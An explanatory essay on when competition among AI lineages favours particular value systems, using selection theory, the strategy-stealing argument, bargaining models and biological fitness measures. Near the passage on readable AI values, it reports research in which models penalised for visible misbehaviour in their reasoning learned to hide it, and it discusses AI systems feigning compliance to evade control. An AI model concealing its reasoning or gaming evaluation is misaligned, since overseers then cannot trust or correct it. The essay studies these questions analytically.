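# What it means for one AI value system to outcompete another in the long run

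## The claim that competition favours some AI values, and what it leaves unsaid

One AI value system outcompetes another when the AI systems that act on it hold a growing share of some quantity, such as computing power or money, while the systems that act on the other hold a shrinking share. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where a type of organism spreads if it leaves more descendants than its rivals. People apply it to AI because developers keep copying, retraining and replacing their systems, and AI systems increasingly help to design their own successors. If some goals bring a system more copies or funding than others, those goals may become common without anyone choosing them for their own sake.

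Claims about which AI values competition favours vary considerably. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, goals pursued through intelligence and keeping options open have a "systematic Darwinian advantage". The AI researcher Beren Millidge, speaking at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025, argued that competition among many AIs may instead produce cooperation and values that people would recognise. In the mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), selection can favour AI systems that help humans even when helping reduces their own reproduction, provided that humans direct their support to the helpful systems and those systems still need it.

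These claims may not contradict one another. Each depends on assumptions about what the AI value systems are competing for, which rivals they face and how long the competition lasts. Until those assumptions are stated, no one can tell whether the claims conflict.

### What a value system is

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defines values as "systematic preferences", the criteria by which someone consistently ranks some options above others. Absolute values always require or forbid something, while relative values only help to pick the better of several acceptable options. A value system is the set of goals and constraints that guide what an AI system, or a line of AI systems, does with its resources, and it can contain both kinds of value. For example, an AI trading agent might have the goal of earning high returns and the constraint of never lying to a client, and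 both may affect how fast its funds grow.

Heylighen himself doubts that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have goals of their own. He argues that their goals come from users' prompts, with no drive for self-preservation behind them. The definition doesn't require such a drive, only that something steers the system's use of resources in a consistent direction, whether training, a standing instruction or an inner motive. Heylighen's point still matters in practice, because when instructions do the steering, two copies of the same model can act on different value systems. The number of copies of a model therefore doesn't show how widespread a value system is.

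A contest between value systems is about whose purposes direct resources, which is a separate question from who does the work or how well the things valued fare. Suppose parents hire a guard to protect their children at night. The guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what those values are about. If a machine guards better than a person, the human guard loses the job, but the parents' values lose nothing and may even gain, since protection has become cheaper. Evidence that AI labour will displace human labour is therefore not evidence that human values will lose out. A value system can also gain resources while the things it values do badly. For example, an AI system devoted to protecting forests might gather resources for a century but spend so few of them on forests that the trees burn anyway.

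### Selection, lineages and shares

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions for selection to operate: individuals in a population differ (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential success), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). The heredity condition is slightly too strong as worded. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, gives a counterexample. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects success by then. Offspring therefore need to inherit the trait, but not their parents' reproductive success. Lewontin dropped the stronger requirement in later versions.

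Applied to values, the test requires that AI systems differ in their values, that successors tend to share their predecessors' values, and that the differences in values cause some systems to gain resources faster than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains that different rates of reproduction alone don't establish whether the trait in question caused the difference or chance did. For example, a developer whose models are unusually honest may also happen to own cheap power stations. Its models would then spread, and honesty with them, even though competition hadn't favoured honesty.

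The conditions are otherwise very permissive. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and expressly allowed for cultural transmission, so a written list of principles passed from one generation of models to the next could count as inheritance. Godfrey-Smith adds that selection can act on variation that someone deliberately directed towards improvement, and that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance in biology. Models can therefore still be subject to selection when engineers choose which ones to keep.

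Selection does not require scarcity either. Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria in more nutrient broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, selection occurs even though neither takes anything from the other.

A lineage is a line of AI instances and their successors, whether these arise by copying, retraining or redesign. A value system's share is the fraction of total copies, compute or wealth that AIs with those values account for. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses similar terms. He treats a program and all its descendants as a lineage, and tracks its share of the population separately from its absolute size. He also warns that an advanced AI may design descendants that have little in common with it after a single generation. The members of a lineage therefore may or may not share a value system. The resident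 is the value system that is already established, and the entrant is the one that arrives in small numbers.

### A worked example

In the simplest case, lineage A, the entrant, holds 1% of all compute and grows by 10% per cycle, while lineage B, the resident, holds 99% and grows by 5%. Each passes on its values perfectly.

The ratio of A's compute to B's starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048, each cycle. A's compute equals B's once the ratio has grown 99-fold, which takes ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05) cycles, or just under 99.

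| Cycle | A's share of compute | B's compute, as a multiple of its start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 52 | 10% | 13 |
| 99 | 50% | 125 |
| 146 | 90% | about 1,240 |
| 198 | 99% | about 15,700 |

B's compute never shrinks, and by the time B loses its majority it has 125 times what it started with. A is still outcompeting B in any ordinary sense of the word. "Outcompete" therefore refers to shares, and a value system can be outcompeted even while its holders gain resources every year.

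A value system can also gain share while shrinking, because changes in share depend only on the ratio of the growth factors. If A shrinks by 5% per cycle and B by 10%, A reaches half of the total compute after 85 cycles, but by then it has little more than 1% of the compute it started with.

### What the example takes for granted

The example counts only compute. If each new generation of A also needed 5% more compute per copy, while B's copies stayed the same size, the number of A's copies would grow by about 4.8% a cycle and B's by 5%. B would then gain share of copies while A gained share of compute, so which one was winning would depend on the measure. A similar disagreement appears in the comments under *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. One reader objected that ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent, and that swarms of small, fast-changing agents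 might beat clever ones. The reply was that ants are not competing with humans for control of the reachable universe. Much of this disagreement about whether intelligence wins comes from measuring success differently, by number of bodies in the objection and by control in the reply.

It also treats each lineage's growth rate as fixed, when the rate depends on both the lineage and its environment, meaning everything outside the lineage that affects its growth. Lewontin describes laboratory work by Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA molecules replicating in a simple mixture. With an inhibitor present, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1 minutes; without it, both doubled every minute. Over 41 minutes, the mutant would gain on the original by a factor of about 1,450 with the inhibitor and not at all without it. Similarly, a rule against deceiving customers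 could slow a lineage's growth in a market without audits but not in one with them.

Another assumption is that A and B do not affect each other's growth. This may hold for bacteria in surplus broth, but by cycle 198 the two lineages together would need about 1.6 million times the compute they started with, and they would be competing for the same chips and electricity well before that. Rivals can also depend on each other. Lewontin cites a fungus, *Neurospora*, in which genetically different nuclei can share one body of cytoplasm. Two mutant types of nucleus that each need an outside supply of the nutrient adenine to replicate alone can replicate together without it, because each provides the enzyme that the other lacks. The mixture generally settles at a stable ratio in which neither type drives the other out, so the growth rate of either type on its own would not predict the outcome.

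Faithful transmission of values is probably the most fragile assumption when AI systems redesign one another. If just one-twentieth of A's compute passed in every cycle to successors with B's values, the compute directed by A's values would grow by only 4.5% (1.10 × 0.95), less than B's 5%. A's values would lose share from the start, even though the systems that held them still earned more than their rivals. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case from the philosopher Robert Brandon, an invented population in which wealthier individuals have more offspring and parents' wealth predicts their children's quite well. Average wealth stays the same despite variation, heredity and differential success, because children tend to end up somewhat poorer than their parents, which exactly cancels the effect of selection.

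Finally, the example sets no time limit on the process. If a cycle is a year, A needs half a century to reach a tenth of all compute and almost a century to reach half. A treaty, a war or a new kind of hardware at year 50 could end the contest with B still far ahead.

Growth also has to be compared per unit of time rather than per cycle, because generations can differ in length. Godfrey-Smith compares two types whose members all split into two, one type every day and the other every two days. Every member has the same number of offspring, but the daily growth factors are 2 and about 1.41, so the faster type spreads. Similarly, an AI lineage that doubles its compute with each new model and releases one every six months outgrows a lineage that triples its compute with each model but releases only one a year.

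Anyone who says that competition favours certain AI values therefore owes an answer to four questions:

- In what currency does the claim count success: copies, compute, wealth, energy, influence?
- Against which rivals, and in what environment?
- Over what period?
- How do values pass from one generation of systems to the next, and how faithfully?

The claims at the start of this section answer the four questions to different degrees. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* restricts itself to "rich environments" and to agents that persist and improve themselves, which partly answers the second question, but it doesn't specify a measure of success or a period. Millidge is more explicit about surroundings, since his argument requires, among other things, that many agents have roughly equal power and meet repeatedly. Lo and Zhao's formal model answers all four questions, but for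 a world much simpler than the real one. They count AI instances, compare a more helpful type with a less helpful one under stated human responses, let each type inherit its behaviour, and measure compounded growth over the long run.

Even a fully specified claim about which values will win does not establish whether they deserve to. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* explicitly offers no assurance that the goals it predicts will prevail would be compatible with human ones. Lo and Zhao find that selection may favour some helpfulness towards humans, but too little for humans to survive. How bad it is to lose also depends on what the losing system values. If B wants to keep a particular forest standing, 125 times its original compute may be enough, however much A has. But if B wants a deciding say in how the world is run, its absolute growth helps little, because that influence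 depends on its share of the total.

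## When a difference in values makes a difference to success

A value system gains or loses share only through how its holders behave or how others treat them. Suppose one AI system aims to protect forests and another aims to compute the digits of pi. If both spend the next century selling services and reinvesting the income in chips, and do so equally well, they grow at the same rate. Their different values affect their success only once one of them starts spending on forests instead of chips.

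People disagree about how much the behavior of capable AI systems would depend on their values. Some expect any far-sighted system to compete in much the same way whatever its values, in which case competition would not select for particular values. Others think that some values would put a system at a lasting disadvantage.

### The strategy-stealing argument

*The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), states the first view in its usual form. The assumption is that if an AI with goals that conflict with human ones has a strategy for gaining influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them about as much influence. This influence would be flexible, so they could decide later what to do with it.

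The name comes from a proof in game theory. In some symmetric games, an extra move can never hurt. The second player can't have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any move and then use the same strategy, and they can't both win. Christiano's version is a claim about the world, and nobody has proved it. He told commenters that he meant it as a premise for other arguments, such as an argument that a certain way of building AI would turn out acceptably if the assumption held.

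Applied to any two value systems, the argument needs four premises:

- Both agents are patient enough to put off spending on their goals while there are still resources to gain.
- The resources they gather are flexible, so that the same compute or money can later serve either goal.
- Each agent can copy the other's strategy, at the same cost and with the same results.
- Each agent can pursue its goals later, because it will still have those goals and they will still be achievable.

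If all four hold, competition favours neither value system. A lineage that starts with 1% of all compute and grows as fast as everyone else still has 1% after any number of cycles. Shares depend on starting positions and luck, and luck can matter a great deal. If two equally good lineages each have an even chance of doubling in any cycle and otherwise stay the same size, a typical gap between them after 100 cycles is a factor of more than 100.

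The argument has some mathematical support in contests for shares of a fixed total. Suppose the rules treat all players alike and a coalition contains three-quarters of them. The coalition can split into three groups, each as large as the opposing side, and have every group use the opponents' strategy. By symmetry, all four groups expect the same share, so the coalition can expect three-quarters of the total, provided it knows the opponents' strategy.

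Even here copying has limits, because a majority can lose to a minority whose strategy it knows and can use. Suppose five players each pick red or blue, and each player in the larger group then pays a dollar to each player in the smaller one. Two allies who pick different colours always win money from the other three, one dollar in total if the three split and three dollars if they all pick the same colour. Two of the three can copy the allies and also gain a dollar between them, but the remaining player then loses two.

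### Putting goals off

Most agents care about the present as well as the future. Christiano handles this by counting only the part of each agent's preferences that concerns the long term. If two agents start out equal and one wants to spend half its resources now, that agent is left with half as much as its rival, or a third of the total, and its share stays at a third. In his view, this gives the more patient agent a one-time advantage but doesn't change how the two compete afterwards.

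Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, objected that a one-time loss might still be enormous. People might conclude on reflection that they should have given the long term far more weight, and by then much of the future would belong to someone else. Christiano shared the worry and added that people may also hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seems like a good idea at the time.

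Christiano's answer also depends on the impatient agent splitting its resources only once. If an agent instead spends an extra 1% of its resources in every cycle, its share of the total keeps shrinking, and eventually falls below that of an agent that spent a large part of its resources once at the beginning. From an equal start, it would hold about 27% of the total after 100 cycles and less than 1% after 500.

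Some goals handicap an AI system because it can't postpone them until the competition is over. A system that wants to save a particular forest has to keep it from burning throughout the competition, and one that cares about living humans has to keep them fed and safe. Rivals may also attack whatever it protects. If protection takes a millionth of the system's resources per cycle, the handicap is trivial, since it would take about 690,000 cycles to halve the system's size relative to an otherwise identical rival. But competition can increase the resources that protection requires. If unrestrained industry heated the planet until the oceans boiled, keeping humans alive would require vast shelters, and a system willing to use only a millionth of its resources on them couldn't build any.

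Goals that can wait may barely slow an AI system's expansion. For example, some self-copying spacecraft spreading between galaxies might carry extra instructions to create happy lives once they finish spreading. If the extra data slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind the others after travelling ten billion light-years. Differences in the spacing of stars would matter far more. The expansion of the universe also puts all but a limited region out of reach, so the delay could not keep growing until it decided which spacecraft prevailed, as it eventually would if they could spread without limit.

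Resources may be less flexible than the argument requires. Someone who wants profits can train an AI system on its quarterly earnings, but it is harder to measure how well a system gathers resources and keeps them available for improving people's lives. If AI systems pursue measurable goals more competently, those goals have an advantage from the start. This advantage comes from the difficulty of getting values into AI systems, and better alignment techniques could remove it. Most of the handicaps below would remain even if every AI system had exactly the values its developers intended.

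### Copying a rival's strategy

Moral constraints are the most obvious obstacle to copying. A trading agent that never lies can't use a strategy that depends on lying. How much this handicaps the agent depends on the environment, as in the earlier case of a market with or without audits, and on the rival. The constraint is no disadvantage against another agent that refuses to lie.

An agent without any such rules may still dislike the effects of the winning strategy. If the fastest way to grow involves creating workers that suffer, or ruling by terror, an agent that cares about suffering or freedom must either refuse and lose share or copy the strategy and bring about what it wanted to prevent. A rival that is indifferent to both can use the strategy without this conflict. The success of liberal societies over the past century is some evidence that decent arrangements compete well, but societies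 tried only a few of the possible arrangements in that time, and none in which AI systems did most of the work.

Persuasion is another obstacle, because its success depends partly on the values being promoted. If people find one set of values easier to accept than another, the less appealing side can match its rival's speeches and advertising budget but still win fewer converts. It could lie about what it wants, but it would have to keep up the lie, and converts to the false version may not support the real one.

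Agents that reflect less can also move sooner. One agent may stop to ask whether a new design is safe or whether its plan is cruel, while another goes ahead. The hasty agent may be making a mistake by its own standards, but it can still gain share if the mistake doesn't slow its growth.

Wei Dai raised a related problem in the discussion under Christiano's essay. He argued that an AI system that stays under human correction has to respect what its users want now, including their errors, and that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. He saw a basic tension between keeping an AI correctable and letting it compete. Christiano replied that users can ask for influence they can later use however they like, and leave the strategy to an AI that knows as much about useful resources as its rivals do. This answer is reasonable if the AI can judge what its users would want after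 careful thought. The two men couldn't agree on what that meant, and other readers also found the discussion confusing.

Copying can fail even when both sides have identical options and neither has moral constraints. Wei Dai uses a small game to show this in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* (consequentialists are agents that judge actions only by their results). At most one of two players, A and B, can win. Each values its own win at 3 and a disaster in which both lose at 0. But A values a win for B at 2, while B values a win for A at 0.

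A moves first and can surrender, pass or press a button. The button gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of disaster. If A passes, B has the same three options, and if B passes too, each wins with a chance of one half. By that stage B would press, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can work this out in advance:

- Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to A.
- Passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because B will then press.
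- Surrendering is worth 2.

So A surrenders, and B wins without anyone taking a risk. If A had valued B's victory as little as B valued A's, A would have pressed and won 60% of the time. Surrendering is the better choice by A's own values, even though those values then lose the contest. More generally, an agent that minds a catastrophe less can credibly threaten to cause one when a more cautious rival can't.

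The result is possible because both players can lose, so the total isn't fixed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the same thread that the real contest would be close to fixed-sum if alignment were solved. He argued that agents concerned with the far future mostly want long-run resources, and that what one side gains, the other mostly loses. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a physical disaster that destroys everything.

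Wei Dai answered that rivals might use up resources to capture more of them. In his toy model, two players each own half of one galaxy and spend part of it to win shares of a second, in proportion to what they spend. In equilibrium, each spends half its holdings, a quarter of a galaxy, and they split the second galaxy equally. Each ends up with 0.75 galaxies, but could have had a full galaxy if they had agreed not to race.

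This waste favours neither player, because their values are the same. Suppose instead that player B cares half as much as player A about what is left of the first galaxy. In equilibrium, B spends twice as much as A (about 0.44 against 0.22) and takes two-thirds of the second galaxy. Value systems that want growth for its own sake are the extreme case of this indifference. Two players who both regret the waste could gain by agreeing to stop, but a player who doesn't mind it has less reason to agree.

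How much this matters in practice depends on whether using up more resources captures more territory. Greenblatt's best guess was that a tiny fraction of the available resources could send huge numbers of probes at nearly the highest possible speed, so using more would add little. Wei Dai thought extra colony ships and warships might still give an advantage. Neither had detailed calculations. Another participant pointed out that most of the ways Christiano lists that the assumption could fail don't depend on whether the total is fixed, so resolving this dispute would not show whether the assumption holds.

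### Keeping the same goals while competing

An agent that puts off pursuing its goals has to make sure that it, or its successors, will still have them later. Much of the disagreement about whether values will eventually stop affecting competitive success, or "decouple" from it, is about how much an agent must give up to preserve its goals.

The simplest argument against decoupling is that some values make agents more productive. An agent that enjoys hard work will gather more resources than one that enjoys leisure. The reply is again the strategy-stealing argument, that with enough foresight the agent that enjoys leisure will work just as hard now and rest later. But that agent must then check that its future self, its copies and the systems it designs will still want leisure. An agent that is happy for any successor to hold power can skip these checks, so it can copy itself more freely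 and try new designs sooner.

Suppose two lineages of AI systems could each grow by 10% per cycle. The careful one uses 2% of its resources to check successors and loses 0.1% to successors with different values. The careless one does no checks and loses 5%. The careless lineage as a whole then grows faster, by 10% compared with 7.8%. But the compute controlled by systems with the original values grows by about 7.7% in the careful lineage and 4.5% in the careless one.

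The careless agent wanted its successors to have power whatever they valued, but this tolerance is itself a value, and it spreads only if successors inherit it. Checks slow a lineage down, but without any checks its successors soon stop resembling it, so a moderate level of care may be the most successful.

Those who expect decoupling point out that computers copy information far more accurately than genes do, and can compare several copies of a file to correct errors. This would protect values very well in a system that never changed. But a system that redesigns itself might copy the part labelled "goals" perfectly, and that part might still work differently once everything around it has changed. Checking for this is likely to take the most effort when an unfamiliar design offers the largest gains.

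Another argument for decoupling starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. If so, a highly capable system could have almost any values. But even if all these systems are possible, some may be harder to build or keep stable than others. Theorems showing that agents with inconsistent preferences waste resources are similarly limited. They give agents a reason to be consistent, but an agent can consistently want a wide range of successors to have power.

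History is weak evidence against decoupling, because the societies that have worked hardest to control their members' values have not generally been the most powerful. The comparison may not carry over to AI systems, which might have much better tools for checking one another's values. A single dominant power could also end outside competition, although its departments or subsystems might still compete for resources.

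None of these arguments is decisive. If competition continues to shape values, an AI system meant to keep gathering resources for humans through a long series of redesigns would be at a disadvantage against less careful rivals. So would a system with any other rigid goal, including one humans would find horrifying.

Differences in values may also affect success most early on. An agent can compete well either because it directly wants what helps it grow or because it works out that growth will serve its other goals. Adaptive values and long-term strategic reasoning can therefore substitute for each other, and agents with little of either lose out. Millidge traces human values to the competition for scarce resources that shaped living things. This fits the argument, since our ancestors evolved useful desires long before anyone could plan a century ahead.

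If early AI systems are short-sighted, selection among them will act mainly on their values until they become good long-term planners, when it will act more on how well they plan. A slight concern for humans is therefore more likely to survive if few generations pass before long-term planners appear. These planners can keep the concern and still do whatever competition requires, as long as acting on it takes few resources.

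### When others respond to an agent's values

So far the argument has assumed that rivals respond only to what an agent does. If they can also see what it wants, they can treat two agents differently even when both behave identically. Economists have studied this possibility since the 1990s in models where preferences determine behaviour, behaviour determines material payoffs, and the preferences that lead to higher payoffs become more common. Lo and Zhao place their work on humans and AI partly in this tradition.

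Suppose one agent proposes how to divide ten units and another accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Offers are in whole units, and proposers want to keep as much as they can. Accommodating responders accept any offer of at least 1. Firm responders reject anything below 4, even though they lose whatever was offered.

If the proposer can see a responder's values, it offers 4 to a firm agent and 1 to an accommodating one. If it can't, the best offer depends on how common firm agents are. Both kinds of agent accept an offer of 4, which leaves the proposer with 6, but only accommodating agents accept an offer of 1, which leaves it with 9. When a fraction *p* of responders are firm, the low offer is worth 9(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 6 if *p* is below one-third.

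| What the proposer knows | Firm agent gets | Accommodating agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| The responder's values | 4 | 1 |
| Only that fewer than a third are firm | 0 | 1 |
| Only that more than a third are firm | 4 | 4 |

Firmness therefore spreads when others can see it, and disappears when it is hidden and rare. When it is hidden but common, everyone benefits from it equally, so selection favours neither those who have it nor those who lack it.

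Partial visibility is probably more realistic. Suppose the proposer can read a responder's values with probability *q* and otherwise learns nothing. While firm agents are rare, they earn 4*q* on average and accommodating agents earn 1, so firmness spreads if *q* is above one-quarter. Once more than a third of agents are firm, proposers offer 4 whenever they can't read the responder's values. Firm agents then always earn 4 and accommodating ones average 4 − 3*q*, so firmness has the advantage even if *q* is only slightly above zero.

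Güth and Yaari (1992) proved that, in a simple bargaining game, a willingness to punish unfair treatment can become established even when punishing lowers one's own payoff. They assumed that players know each other's preferences and that preferences spread according to the material payoffs they bring. The willingness to punish succeeds because other players see it and make better offers, so agents rarely have to carry out the punishment.

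Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) treated the question more generally. In their model, random pairs of individuals play a game, and a pattern of play is stable if small groups with other preferences can't enter and upset it. When players can see each other's preferences, a stable pattern must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give both players a higher material payoff if both used it. Otherwise newcomers could recognise each other and use the better strategy among themselves, while treating everyone else as the existing population does.

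When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must instead be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, which means that neither player could gain materially by changing only its own behaviour. The players may have other goals, but they have to act as if they wanted material success. Wasteful equilibria can then persist. For outcomes in which everyone plays a definite action, these results largely hold when preferences are almost always or almost never visible. However, even a very small chance of seeing another player's preferences can upset some wasteful equilibria.

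Alger and Weibull (2013) kept preferences hidden but dropped the assumption that individuals meet at random. In the stable preference they found, the agent puts weight 1 − *κ* on its own material payoff given what the other actually does, and weight *κ* on the payoff it would get if the other acted the same way. The stable value of *κ* equals how strongly individuals tend to meet their own type, which for a rare type is roughly the chance that its partner is of the same type.

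For example, suppose an agent can help its partner by 3 units at a cost of 1 to itself. Helping adds 3*κ* − 1 to what the agent cares about, so it helps if *κ* is more than one-third. With random meetings, *κ* is zero and the agent acts purely for its own material gain. Even a stable type can't exclude newcomers that behave exactly as it does, whatever their values, because selection acts on behavior.

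### Readable AI values

The proportion of meetings between like agents could be much higher for AI systems than for people, because developers run many copies of the same model. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. If copies mostly deal with other copies, and each lineage keeps what its members earn, helping one another could benefit the lineage even when no agent can tell what another values. That wouldn't mean the copies would also help outsiders.

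AI values might also become far easier to read than human ones. An AI system could let another inspect its code, or run on hardware that proves which model is in use. This would allow some strategies that an agent with hidden values can't copy. A patient agent that saw firm responders receiving 4 units could modify itself to reject lower offers and show proposers the change. Its other goals could stay the same, so in one respect strategy-stealing would work better than before. But the agent has to follow the new rule even when accepting a lower offer would leave it better off, so it has changed part of its value system to compete.

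Fair agents wouldn't necessarily do better if agents could read each other's values. If agents can prove that they reject anything below 4, they can also prove that they reject anything below 9, and a proposer that only wants to maximise its own share will offer 9 and keep 1. Proposers could respond by committing never to offer more than 5, and two agents with incompatible commitments would both get nothing. An accommodating agent would lose the protection it had when proposers couldn't distinguish it from firm ones.

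Much also depends on whether others can verify an agent's values or only see signs of them. An accommodating agent that passes for a firm one is also offered 4. If imitators became so common that fewer than a third of the seemingly firm agents were actually firm, proposers would go back to offering 1. The imitators would accept, while the firm agents would refuse and get nothing.

Lo and Zhao find a similar threshold when humans judge which AI systems are helpful. If humans direct support to helpful systems with less than a minimum accuracy, selection favours systems that aren't helpful at all. Strong penalties for bad behaviour may not solve the problem, because when evaluation is imperfect, they can make it more rewarding to appear compliant or evade control. Lo and Zhao cite 2025 research in which developers penalised AI models for misbehaviour that showed up in their written reasoning.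 Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it.

Evaluating AI systems also takes effort, and in Lo and Zhao's model, the people who carefully check which systems deserve support bear that burden themselves. If everyone shares the benefits equally, selection favours people who leave the checking to others. Even when checkers get some private benefit, checking survives only if enough people already do it. So even if people could in principle tell what values an AI system has, those values might have little effect on competition because too few people check.

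## What is counted: copies, compute, wealth, energy or influence

Even when values affect how lineages fare, which lineage is winning can depend on what is counted. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, counted 418 million downloads of Google's open models in 2026 up to mid-August (Fortune, 2026), and 2,045 million of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba (The Next Web, *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*). By downloads, Qwen was almost five times as common. But Google held more computing power than anyone else, about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, as the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Who owns the world's compute?*

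Biologists have faced the same problem for much longer. Their term for success under selection is "fitness", and they have measured it in many ways. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, by Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, opens with a 1976 remark that fitness is "something everyone understands but that no one can define precisely".

### Lifetime successors and growth rate

Most of the argument has been about two measures. R0 is the average number of offspring an individual leaves over its life, and r is the rate at which a lineage grows per unit of time. If individuals give birth at a rate of 0.2 per day and die at a rate of 0.1 per day, they live ten days on average and leave two offspring, so R0 is 2 and r is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 per day. Doubling both rates leaves R0 at 2 but raises r to 0.2 per day.

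The earlier comparison between a type that splits every day and one that splits every two days used growth per unit of time. That was the right measure because both types had unlimited room. Once room runs out, the type that scores higher on this measure can still be outcompeted.

Suppose each instance in lineage A runs for one cycle, launches two successors and shuts down. Each instance in lineage B runs for two cycles, launches three successors and shuts down. R0 is 2 for A and 3 for B. With unlimited room, A doubles every cycle, while B triples every two cycles, or grows by a factor of about 1.73 per cycle. The growth rate r is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per cycle for A and (ln 3)/2 ≈ 0.55 for B. After 20 cycles, one A instance has become about a million and one B instance about 59,000.

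Now suppose crowding acts only at launch. Many new instances can't find a free place on a server, but those that do can keep it until they finish. If A is established and its numbers are steady, half of all launches must succeed, so that each instance leaves 2 × ½ = 1 successor. When a few B instances enter, each leaves 3 × ½ = 1.5, so B grows by half every two cycles while A only replaces itself. Once B has taken over, only a third of launches succeed. An A instance would then leave two-thirds of a successor, so A can't come back.

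Crowding could instead remove instances at the same rate at every age, for example because server owners keep reclaiming machines. With A as the resident, half of all instances must survive each cycle. A B instance has to survive two cycles before it launches anything, and only a quarter do, so each B instance leaves an average of 3 × ¼ = 0.75 successors and B dies out.

| Environment | Successors per A instance | Successors per B instance | Winner |
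|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited room | 2 after one cycle | 3 after two cycles | A |
| Crowding at launch, A resident | 1 | 1.5 | B |
| Constant removal, A resident | 1 | 0.75 | A |

A and B are the same in every row. The system with the higher R0 wins when crowding acts at launch, and the one with the higher r wins when crowding removes instances at a constant rate. The two measures rank A and B differently only because B leaves more than two successors but fewer than four. If B left five, it would win in all three environments.

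The example is adapted from Diekmann's *A Beginner's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics* (2004), which models organisms that breed once, at either one or two years old, and then die. In another version of the model, young individuals crowd only the young and older ones crowd only the old. Under that rule, A and B both survive if B on its own would lose more than a third of its instances in the second cycle. They settle where half of all launches succeed and two-thirds of B's instances survive their second cycle, so each A instance leaves 2 × ½ = 1 successor and each B instance leaves 3 × ½ × ⅔ = 1. Neither R0 nor r, measured in an empty environment, would predict this coexistence.

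*On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific* (Mylius and Diekmann, 1995) showed that whether R0 or r is the right measure of fitness depends on how crowding acts. Biologists had argued for years over which was the true measure. *When Does Evolution Optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996) gave the conditions under which selection maximises any single score.

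Sometimes neither r nor R0 is the right measure. *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity* (Dieckmann and Ferrière, 2004) describes animals that can mature later to breed faster as adults. If crowding adds equally to the death rates of young and old, selection favours the highest r. If it raises only the death rate of the young, selection favours the highest value of ln R0 divided by the age at maturity, with R0 measured in an uncrowded environment. Animals that take longer to mature are exposed to crowding for longer, which R0 alone doesn't account for. An AI lineage with long training runs would have a similar handicap if rivals could outbid it for chips at any point before a run finished.

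Both measures can also matter in the same contest. *The nest site lottery* (Argasinski and Broom, 2013) models a population in which adults hold their nest sites until they die and newborns draw lots for the vacant ones. Selection favours the types with the highest R0, and if several tie, the one with the fastest turnover does best. Suppose two entrants each start with 1% of the sites and have the same R0, which is higher than the resident's, but one has twice the birth and death rates of the other. By the time they have displaced the resident, the faster one holds about 90% of the sites and the slower one about 10%, and their shares then stop changing.

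### Better competitors, but no faster growth

Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, explains that a type can become better at outgrowing its rivals without its population ever growing faster. If fitness were the same as growth, and selection kept raising fitness, living things should multiply far faster now than they did in the Triassic, which nobody believes.

One of her examples is a laboratory experiment in which populations of *E. coli* bacteria have evolved for more than 73,000 generations. Wikipedia stated in 2021 that after 20,000 generations the bacteria grew about 70% faster than their ancestors. In the source it cited, the evolved bacteria usually outnumbered their ancestors when the two competed, but produced fewer cells when each grew alone. The evolved cells are also larger, so counting them and weighing them give different impressions of how well they are doing.

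Kokko then works out what a 70% advantage could mean if ancestors and descendants start with a million individuals each:

- The ancestors double to 2 million while the descendants reach 3.4 million.
- The ancestors stay at 1 million while the descendants reach 1.7 million.
- The total can't exceed 2 million, so the ancestors fall to about 741,000 while the descendants rise to about 1,259,000.

In every case, the descendants' share rises from 50% to 63%. But in the last case, once the ancestors are gone, each descendant leaves one successor on average, as each ancestor did before the descendants appeared. Being better than the ancestors had given the descendants 0.7 extra successors each, which they lost when their neighbours became as good as they were.

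The same could happen to AI sales agents that become 70% better at winning customers from one another while the number of customers stays fixed. Once every agent has improved, average sales are the same as at the start. Someone who looked only at average growth would see no change, even though selection had been strong throughout.

Competition can also reduce total output. Trees grow tall to avoid one another's shade, but the forest as a whole receives no more light, and the energy that goes into trunks can't go into seeds. Crop breeders have raised yields by making plants shorter. If AI lineages spend more and more on outbidding or out-advertising each other, the winning values could be those that leave the fewest resources for anything else.

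### Energy, thrift and contests

A more basic problem with counting individuals is that they differ in size and it isn't always clear where one ends and another begins. In *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy* (1980), Van Valen proposed counting energy instead. He argued that energy drives every living process, and that organisms compete for light, water or space only because these let them control more energy. In his view, fitness is roughly the energy a lineage has left for growth and reproduction after maintaining itself. He called energy the "single ultimate currency" and thought the total available to living things was nearly constant, so a gain for one species meant a loss for others.

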